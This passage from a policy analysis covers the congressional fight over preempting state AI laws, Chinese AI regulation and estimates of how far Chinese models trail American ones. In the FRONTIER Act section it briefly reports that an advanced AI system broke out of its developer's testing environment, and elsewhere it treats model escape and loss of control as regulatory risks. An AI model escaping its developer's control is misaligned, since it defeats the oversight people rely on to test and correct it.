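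The 1998 act resembles the proposed AI moratorium in that it stopped states from singling out the internet but left ordinary sales taxes alone, much as Obernolte said that states could go on applying ordinary consumer law to AI. The differences matter more. When Congress banned taxes on internet access, states lost revenue, but the ban did not expose anyone to a danger that the taxes had been preventing. Safety laws are meant to prevent harm, so the effect of suspending them depends on what they would have prevented, and the history of internet taxes provides no evidence about that. The 1998 act also let states that already taxed internet access continue for years, whereas the House ban would have halted existing AI laws at once.

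In September Thierer added other industries in which Congress had overridden the states, including railroads, aviation and medical devices. Federal agencies regulate safety in all of these industries, so they are good precedents for replacing state rules with federal ones but give little support to suspending state rules without replacing them.

### The states reply

Gonzalez and Hester's group answered the China argument in a letter responding to a *Lawfare* article by Thierer and Kevin Frazier. They argue that American and Chinese developers build the same kind of model with the same techniques and similar data, so their results are converging and neither side will win a lasting advantage. In their view, large companies will absorb the cost of regulation, which is trivial for a firm worth a trillion dollars. They add that China has caught up despite regulating AI more at the national level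 than the United States does.

The convergence claim, like Abiri's, counts against the stakes premise. The legislators' claim about cost is weaker. They fault Frazier and Thierer for not estimating what regulation costs, but call the costs "relatively modest" without giving an estimate of their own. They also discuss only giant companies, so they do not answer the strongest part of Thierer's case, which is about small ones.

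The letter's second, better reply is that Frazier and Thierer compare a patchwork of state laws with one coherent federal law, when the real alternative in 2025 was almost no AI law at all. That accurately describes what H.R. 1 offered. The letter also appeals to the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. This objection is probably more persuasive politically than legally, because courts have long allowed Congress to override state laws that affect interstate commerce.

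Forty state attorneys general, Republicans and Democrats, also wrote to Congress against the ban in May 2025. They objected to losing state laws on AI-generated explicit images, deceptive deepfakes and software that landlords use to set rents while Congress had nothing to replace them. The attorneys general enforce these laws, so they have an interest in keeping them. But they object to the net benefit premise, and a member of Congress could accept their objection while agreeing with everything Bilirakis said about China.

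### The Senate version and the 99 to 1 vote

Republicans were moving H.R. 1 through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws alone does not qualify, so in June Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants. A state that took the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, asked for changes. Cruz then said the condition applied only to $500 million of new money. Cantwell argued that the wording still put at risk the $42 billion that Congress had already set aside for broadband.

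This version fit the China argument poorly. A condition on grants puts the most pressure on states that badly need the money, and many of those have few AI laws. California could have turned down its share and kept regulating, so a senator who believed its rules would let China win the AI race could not rely on this measure to stop them.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected on other grounds. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had worked for years on a federal bill to protect children online. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics warned that companies would use this phrase to challenge those laws in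 court. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own.

Cruz then abandoned the compromise. On the Senate floor he said that China and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, were among those who hated the moratorium. China would have reason to dislike the moratorium if it made American companies faster, but whether it would was in dispute. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to strike the moratorium. Cruz voted for the amendment, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

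The lopsided vote is weaker evidence of opposition to a moratorium than the margin suggests. Cruz had not changed his mind about China in two days. With the Democrats united against the ban, four Republicans were enough to remove it, and once the compromise had collapsed, the ban's other supporters had no reason to vote for a measure that was sure to lose. The vote is good evidence that the moratorium could no longer pass in that form, but it does not show how many senators would have accepted a different version.

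Opponents gave reasons that had little to do with China. Blackburn talked about children and musicians, and Insurance Journal likewise reports that opponents feared the ban would thwart controls on child safety and copyright. Some objected to settling such a large question in a budget bill. Josh Hawley defended the right of states to act and attacked the power of the technology companies. He can't easily be called complacent about China, since in January 2025 he had introduced a bill to cut American AI trade and research ties with it. That September, he and Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced models for federal evaluation before deployment.

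A few Republicans, including at least one of the Senate's strongest critics of China, decided that the race was not a good enough reason to suspend state laws with nothing in their place. The vote was not a judgment on whether a race exists or whether it is close.

### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again within five months. In mid-November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were considering adding preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill on military policy and spending. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) and *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describe this as a revival of the summer's effort. The bill was useful for this purpose because Congress passes it every year. It also suited the China argument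 because supporters could present state AI laws as a national defense problem.

On November 18 Trump called on social media for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Without it, he wrote, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had been making a similar argument about China's streamlined rules. Yet the same day, while hosting the Saudi crown prince, Trump said the United States was "leading by a lot".

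The two remarks can both be true only if state laws severely slow the United States, because a rival that is far behind would not otherwise catch up "easily". Trump offered no evidence that state laws had this effect.

Trump asked for a federal standard, which the summer's moratorium had not included. Several versions were under discussion, according to Insurance Journal, and some would have exempted AI companies from state regulation if they accepted federal standards in other areas, such as child safety. That condition was meant to address the objection that had defeated Blackburn's compromise. The offer came too late or was too small, and in early December congressional leaders left preemption out of the defense bill.

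One reply came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) accepts that the United States must win, but argues that the winner is the country whose people use AI, not simply the one that develops it first. In Dorsey's account, China's government can order people to adopt AI, while American companies have to persuade them, and people do not use products they distrust. Dorsey cites surveys in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, see AI products as more beneficial than harmful. In another survey, about three in four people said they would trust AI more if regulations or similar assurances were in place.

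If Dorsey is right, some rules speed up the part of the race that matters, so the drag premise is false for them. The evidence is suggestive at best. A government can compel people to use software, but that does not explain why 83 percent of them would think well of it. Still, people who tell a survey that regulation would increase their trust may not act differently when a law passes. Dorsey's argument also works better for consumer products than for frontier research, where the number of willing customers matters less.

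Dorsey proposes that Congress pass federal standards first and then preempt the state laws that conflict with them. Blackburn took a similar position in June, which shows why the debate over preemption continued after two proposals to ban state AI laws without setting federal standards failed.

### The executive order of December 2025

When Congress would not act, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so Trump directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over them. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding, an idea also found in Cruz's June version. The order also called for a legislative proposal that would set a federal framework and leave state child-safety laws in place.

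The order describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and presents excessive state regulation as an obstacle to winning it. This argument may persuade Congress, but it is of limited use in a lawsuit. A judge hearing a challenge to a state AI law would ask whether the law conflicts with federal law or burdens interstate commerce too heavily. The speed of Chinese AI development is not part of either test. The threat to funding could still deter a state that expected to win in court, since a poor state may give up the law to keep the money.

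### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

By the summer of 2026, the serious proposals in the House offered something in return for overriding state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the change in attitude to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyber operations. Until then, Bullock writes, the White House had dealt with AI's security risks mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

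The Great American AI Act, the 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on its use or deployment. Thierer had recommended a similar distinction the previous September. Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office listed the laws the bill would override: a California law on disclosing training data, part of another on marking AI-generated content, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the bill would "federalize". State attorneys general could enforce the federal versions. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, and violations could cost them up to $1 million a day.

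China played a small part in the public case for this draft. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes six members of Congress, and only one, Rep. Erin Houchin of Indiana, names China. She warned against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Obernolte spoke of continuing to "lead the world in AI", and Trahan of not "smothering American innovation". Both phrases are compatible with the China argument but don't mention China. Three of the six members were Democrats, and a sponsor who needs votes from both parties has reason to prefer language both can use.

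The draft's critics also said little about China. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn the floor that states had built "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted a national standard to protect "at least as much as it preempts". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption meant it would do more harm than good as written.

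The distinction between development and use helps explain the worry. A state law forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm looks like a rule about use, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue in court that the state was regulating development. Democrats were also divided, and a leading House Democrat undercut the draft, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

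In July the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic risks that the bill addresses. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June version. Carson's group, ARI, still objected to the override of state safeguards and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

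Houchin's statements changed between the two bills. In July she no longer mentioned China or the patchwork. An advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and she said that innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries", as Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) records. Her positions were compatible, since she could oppose fifty sets of state rules and still want one federal set. But in June she had used foreign competition to argue for overriding state rules, and in July she used it to argue for having federal ones.

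The small-firm argument changed too. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the July bill for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and leaving startups alone. Such a size threshold answers Thierer's worry about the entrepreneur in the garage without overriding state law, and a state can write one into its own law. On frontier safety, the remaining patchwork complaint is that a few very large companies would have to deal with several similar laws.

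In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, one of those companies, had been showing to congressional offices as its own proposal. The bill would override some state AI laws and let the federal government block a model only under narrow conditions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would register with the Commerce Department and report such risks to it within 72 hours.

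Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop legally than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and left out some newer ideas, including Amodei's on pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would be content with. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic said it would revise the draft and conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

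In its statement to Politico, Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" and did not mention China. The company was offering to accept federal oversight in exchange for preemption, so a warning that oversight helps China would have undercut its offer.

The main alternative to the ceiling Carson complained about is a federal floor, which would set a national minimum for every large developer and let states demand more. The FRONTIER Act leaves room for stronger state laws on matters such as child safety and privacy, but not on the catastrophic risks it covers. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that a House Democratic panel was considering which AI policies to take up if the party won the majority in the midterm elections. A floor on catastrophic risk would answer the objection that Congress is taking protection away, but it would revive the complaint about a patchwork, because states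 could still adopt stricter rules that differ from one another. Members who cite China against such a plan would need to show how much those differences slow the few companies that build frontier models.

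## What rules Chinese AI developers work under

People who complain about a patchwork of state laws often also claim that Chinese developers have an easier time with their government. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the best-known version of this claim at a Financial Times conference in London on November 5, 2025. He told the newspaper that "China is going to win the AI race". He said American states were considering rules that could result in "50 new regulations", while Beijing was subsidizing energy for companies that ran Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). "Power is free," he added, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US* (2025).

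In these quotations Huang compares an American regulatory cost with a Chinese subsidy, but he does not describe any Chinese rule. News reports went further. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'* says he pointed to "fewer regulatory hurdles" in China, and Insurance Journal says he told them "streamlined regulation" gives Beijing an advantage. He may well believe both. But cheap electricity is different from light regulation, and Congress could subsidize power without changing any AI law. Huang also had a business interest in how Washington saw China, because the Trump administration was barring Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips there, in a market he has valued at $50 billion.

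President Trump did not describe China's own rules when he called for one federal standard, and neither did anyone at the May 2025 Commerce hearing.

Huang's figure of fifty does contain a valid, narrower point. China's main AI rules are national, so developers in Shanghai and Shenzhen work from the same text. A single federal law would give American developers the same advantage, however strict it was. The asymmetry premise also requires China's rules to be light.

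### The rules in order

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has written most of the rules, usually with other agencies. Matt Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations since 2021. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

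China regulated recommendation algorithms first. Since March 2022, companies whose feeds can sway public opinion have had to file their algorithms with the CAC and let users switch off personalized recommendations. Rules on deepfakes, in force since January 2023, require providers to label realistic synthetic media and verify who their users are. Sheehan points out that each new regulation reuses tools from earlier ones, and the CAC started from the filing system for feeds when it had to respond to ChatGPT.

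The Chinese rules that matter most to developers of language models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Seven agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August. A model offered to the public must reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry before launch (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026, *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*).

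Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible or audible notice and a hidden marker in the file, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that in 2026 the CAC sanctioned Jianying and Jimeng AI, two apps from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, over labeling violations. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labeling as a main reason enforcement intensified that year. Local regulators had already acted against companies that offered AI services without filing them, and Shanghai's regulators ran a special campaign targeting generative AI companies in late 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*.

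The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, put AI into a national statute for the first time, with provisions that support research and call for ethical norms and risk assessment. But it creates no new binding obligations for AI developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* also states that the AI provisions set no detailed duties, and that their value is as a legal basis for later rules.

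Two sets of stricter rules came in April 2026. Ten agencies told organizations working on AI to set up internal ethics committees, and linked the ethics review to the algorithm filing. Projects also need a review by outside experts, organized by government departments, if they could influence public opinion or human emotions, or if they make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake.

The same month, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. A draft had appeared in December 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the burden would depend on whether the rules covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final rules took the narrower scope, leaving out customer service bots and workplace assistants. They were softer than the draft overall but tougher on child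 protection, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

When the softened rules took effect on July 15, 2026, two of China's largest chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, shut down the feature that let people create and talk to customized characters. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that Tencent had removed a similar feature in June and that users protested at losing their chat histories. Regulation may not be the whole explanation. Doubao called the change a product adjustment, and an industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) said the companies might also have wanted to cut spending on something that made little money. If an American company dropped a popular feature nationwide on the day a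 law took effect, opponents of AI regulation would probably cite it at the next Senate hearing as an example of overregulation.

In the fall of 2026, China's Supreme People's Court took a more lenient approach, issuing an opinion that makes providers of generative AI services liable for harm only if they were at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The official commentary adds that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, and the standard is stricter for robots.

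That October the government also proposed export controls on AI, which raised fears that it would stop companies from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A column in the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply of these models but had not decided to do so. Webster (2026) had reached a similar view in August in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noting that Chinese leaders insist on both openness and control and had not settled how to balance them.

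China does not yet have a national law devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reports that an official of the state planning agency promised on November 3, 2026, to speed up work on a comprehensive one. The legislature had put the subject in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had not published a draft. At the session that ended on November 6, it ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization but passed no AI law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

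Scholars have written their own drafts of an AI law. One from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would set up a dedicated regulator and license high-risk AI activities, similar to what Sam Altman asked the Senate for in 2023. A group at Nanjing University prefers a short law of principles that leaves the specifics to later regulations. A senator who said today that China has no AI law would be correct, but would mislead listeners about what a Chinese company has to do before it can launch a chatbot.

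### How a chatbot reaches the public

China's 2023 measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". These requirements would likely apply to a company that trains its own language model and uses it to offer a public chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people.

The company first checks its training data. Under TC260-003, a technical standard from the national cybersecurity standards committee, it should sample 4,000 items from each body of text. If more than 200 of them (5 percent) contain "illegal and negative information", the company may not use that source. The category includes much that is legal elsewhere. Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that this test keeps out data the Communist Party finds politically inconvenient.

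The company then asks the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, which range from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The standard tests refusals separately, so a model cannot pass simply by refusing to answer. The model must decline at least 95 percent of the questions it should decline and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

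Once it has the results, the company files the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office, a procedure that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing". The company can launch the service after officials review the material and approve it. It must then show users the model's name and filing number, label what the chatbot produces, and suspend users who repeatedly try to provoke forbidden answers.

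Sheehan writes that some companies waited several months in the early period, and that others looked at the requirements and moved into industrial uses of AI instead. But Hogue-Spears, in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, argues that published requirements speed up companies that prepare for them. He points out that the search company Baidu released its Ernie Bot on August 31, 2023, 16 days after the measures took effect. The 16-day figure understates the wait, because Baidu had unveiled Ernie Bot in March and offered it only by invitation until the public release more than five months later.

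The number of approvals has grown quickly since then.

| Date | Generative AI services filed (cumulative) |
| --- | --- |
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| April 2025 | 346 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| February 2026 | 796 |

The first three figures come from a CAC report summarized in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and the April 2025 figure comes from Hogue-Spears. The last two come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. They work out to about 20 approvals a month in 2024 and 37 a month in 2025, so officials were clearly not stifling the industry. But the totals leave out companies that gave up or are still waiting, so they cannot show that the wait became shorter. Sheehan thinks the process did improve.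 He says regulators knew little about how AI worked when they began meeting with companies in 2022, and that years of writing tests and reading results have made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable". If Huang meant this when he praised China's streamlined rules, he was describing the result of several years of regulation.

A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed is exempt from this process and only has to register the app with a local office. By the end of February 2026, 481 apps or functions had been registered this way. The company that made the model bears most of the burden, which spares many small firms of the kind Adam Thierer worried about when he argued for overriding American state laws.

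Research and internal tools fall outside the 2023 measures. The draft companion rules also left out companies' in-house use and products for users abroad, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. So a Chinese developer needs no approval under the generative AI measures to train a larger model, and can work on the next one while officials examine the last. Gary Marcus proposed a similar division between research and release to the Senate in 2023. The content rules still affect research, because a company that intends to launch a model has to train it on data that will pass the sampling. Wong and Fedasiuk note that DeepSeek's open-weight models keep reflecting official views even after researchers download them and remove the basic filters. The ethics rules of April 2026 may also apply to some research, because they cover AI projects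 and not only public services.

### Did the rules hold China back?

Sheehan argues that the rules clearly did not hold China's AI industry back enough to matter. When the generative AI measures took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind America's and seemed likely to fall further behind. But Chinese companies largely caught up, and at the start of 2025 DeepSeek's success wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology stocks. They did so under what Sheehan calls the world's "most extensive and burdensome" AI regulations, which included far heavier vetting of data and models than anything in either version of Trump's testing order.

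Regulation "didn't cause it to catch up", he writes, and Washington should not copy Beijing. He gives most of the credit to researchers, capital and engineering, and thinks these also explain why American companies, with much more money and computing power, have since regained some of their advantage. He gives some credit to the way China regulates, which officials sum up as "small, fast, flexible". The rules are narrow, deal with particular problems and are quickly revised, and they leave details to standards that companies help to write.

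This is good evidence against the claim that any regulatory delay is fatal. It is weaker evidence that rules do no harm, because nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without them, and Sheehan reports that some dropped out. He also does not discuss how delay might affect leaders and followers differently. A company that is behind can make up for months lost in review by studying its rivals' published methods, but the leader has nobody to copy. An American senator could therefore accept everything Sheehan says about China and still worry that the same delay would hurt the leader more.

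Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, disputes the premise that China regulates AI heavily. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that the approach is strategically lenient. In her view, the 2023 measures and related local laws give the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to companies and investors that the government wants the industry to grow. She argues that this may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but warns that the leniency could also lead to accidents. In earlier work that Abiri cites, Zhang argued that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to steer large companies toward technologies such as AI.

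Her best evidence is how the CAC loosened the generative AI measures between the draft of April 2023 and the final text that July. The draft covered research and development as well as services. It made providers responsible for ensuring that training data was true and accurate, required all generated content to be accurate, and gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. It also required security assessments for all public services and real identities from users, and it set specific fines. The final measures exempted research, limited the assessment to services that could influence public opinion, and required providers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. They dropped the three-month deadline, the real-name rule and the specific fines.

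No language model could have met the draft's demand for accuracy, so some of the loosening only made the rules possible to obey. The rest was a concession to industry. The softened companion rules and the court opinion on fault fit the same pattern. But the data sampling and question tests remained, and a rule can be much lighter than its draft and still demand more than anything required of an American company. Zhang also wrote before the labeling rules, the companion rules and the enforcement of 2026, which look less lenient than the measures she analyzed.

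Sheehan describes China's regulators as flexible and Zhang describes them as deliberately lenient, but both think the government wants its companies to succeed. Together their accounts suggest a better argument for the asymmetry premise than any that speakers in Congress have made. The CAC can soften a standard whenever it decides that the race requires it, whereas an American statute binds until Congress changes it. But the same discretion can also hurt companies, and developers who cannot predict what officials will want next year may not feel lightly regulated. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its completed purchase, for about $2 billion, of the AI startup Manus, and in July the Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and the model developer Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, as Hogue-Spears recounts.

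### Content control and frontier safety

The question tests for a Chinese chatbot mainly concern what it tells its users. American proposals on frontier models mostly concern whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, or could escape its developer's control. A company could spend months satisfying the CAC about its chatbot's answers on Taiwan and age discrimination and learn very little about these risks.

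China has issued mainly guidance on these dangers. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 by bodies under the CAC, lists loss of control as a risk and calls for "circuit breakers" that let people halt a system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stresses that the framework is not binding, though it may preview later standards and regulations. A third edition, published in September 2026, also covers AI agents and open-source models.

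Chinese officials have become more vocal about AI risk. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for constant refinement of "measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI compiled the memo to show that Beijing is willing to coordinate, so it is a selection of encouraging statements. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks to be set up swiftly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of very advanced AI, yet ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

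Hogue-Spears predicts, plausibly, that China could quickly turn its statements into rules. The filing system already collects information on training data, algorithms and safety controls, so regulators could add tests for cyber abilities without a new legal theory.

In the summer of 2026, Washington held back frontier models on security grounds. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, then released it broadly 13 days later. Neither delay came from an AI safety statute, and neither was as long as the early waits in China. But Hogue-Spears also notes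 that no Chinese company had yet released a model with comparable cyber abilities, so Beijing had not faced the same decision.

### Chinese and American duties compared

China is stricter than the United States on some duties but not on others. The American column below is brief because most of the binding US rules are state laws, which vary from state to state.

| Duty | China | United States | Is "stricter" the right word for China? |
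| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and filing before a public chatbot launches | Compulsory for services that can sway opinion | Voluntary federal testing, up to 30 days | Yes |
| Political content of answers | Must reflect "core socialist values" | No such duty | No. This is censorship, a different kind of rule |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Visible and hidden labels, nationwide | Some state laws, including California's | Yes, in reach |
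| AI companions | National rules since July 2026 | State laws, mostly on children and suicide prevention | Yes, in scope |
| Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Mainly guidance | Binding duties in California; no federal statute | No. The clearer binding duties are American |
| Research and internal use | Outside the generative AI measures; ethics review for some projects | No general duty | Slightly |

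The row on political content explains much of the confusion. Sheehan is right that vetting answers takes Chinese companies time and money, which matters in a race whatever the purpose of the vetting. But if the US government ordered chatbots to reflect official values, it would almost certainly lose in court under the First Amendment, and none of the congressional bills in this debate would try it. China's experience with censorship is therefore some evidence of how much delay an industry can absorb, but little evidence of whether testing models for dangerous abilities is worthwhile.

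According to Just Security, the United States could learn from China's approach to AI companions, because American law is fragmented and does not treat emotional dependence as a risk for adults. California goes further than China on catastrophic risk. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to reduce and disclose such risks, with penalties of up to $1 million.

China's strict domestic rules can also give its companies an advantage abroad. Wong and Fedasiuk, both fellows of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warn that other countries may adopt Chinese-style data audits, registries and labels along with cheap Chinese models and equipment. Chinese products would already comply, while American companies would have to build a separate version for each market, stay out, or accept censorship and take the blame for it at home. This is mostly a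 risk so far, and their examples include announcements of joint standards with Laos and Cambodia, which are small markets. They still want the US government to help write international rules, for much the same reason that Brad Smith of Microsoft gave the Senate in 2025.

The relevant comparison for Congress is between China's rules and the ones it might pass. The month of voluntary testing in Trump's order is lighter than the review a public chatbot goes through in China, so the claim that Chinese developers face lighter rules is false as an argument against the order. The claim is more accurate as an argument against the FRONTIER Act, whose duties on catastrophic risk have no clear binding counterpart in China, though publishing a safety framework is a modest burden. It is most accurate as an argument against the waiting period that Dario Amodei proposed for research inside the leading companies.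 China's generative AI measures don't cover that kind of internal work, and Chinese developers face no known rule like the proposed wait.

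## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from a couple of weeks to nine months. Analysts can't observe the gap directly because the models come out on different days with unequal abilities. Instead, they score the models on tests and estimate when the best American model performed about as well as the best Chinese one does now. Much of the spread in the estimates comes from the choice of tests. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal would be longer than the lowest estimate of the American lead and about a third of the highest.

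### Epoch AI's index

The longest record of the gap comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones on Epoch's index by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model released by then and counted back to the last day on which the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. Every model that topped the index in those years was American.

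Under this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops. An estimate made the week of a big Chinese launch therefore shows the lag at its shortest, which is when most people write about it. By December 2025, when Epoch's data end, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, which came out that April, so the lag had reached about eight months.

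A later Epoch AI analysis found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla also found a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Epoch's four months cannot be compared directly with the earlier figure of seven, because Epoch had changed its rule for deciding when a model had caught up. It now recalculated the index many times on random redraws of the test results and used a generous standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. If Epoch had required a strictly higher score, the average would have been six months. Epoch's earlier comparison of open and closed models had found a lag of three months, so on that comparison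 the gap had grown slightly.

### DeepSeek V4 and the government's test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body within NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind American models. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two are not public, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model on their questions.

CAISI adapted its method from exam scoring, treating AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and it is 50 percent when the two are equal. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5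 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. CAISI estimated the gap in months by comparing scores with release dates. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

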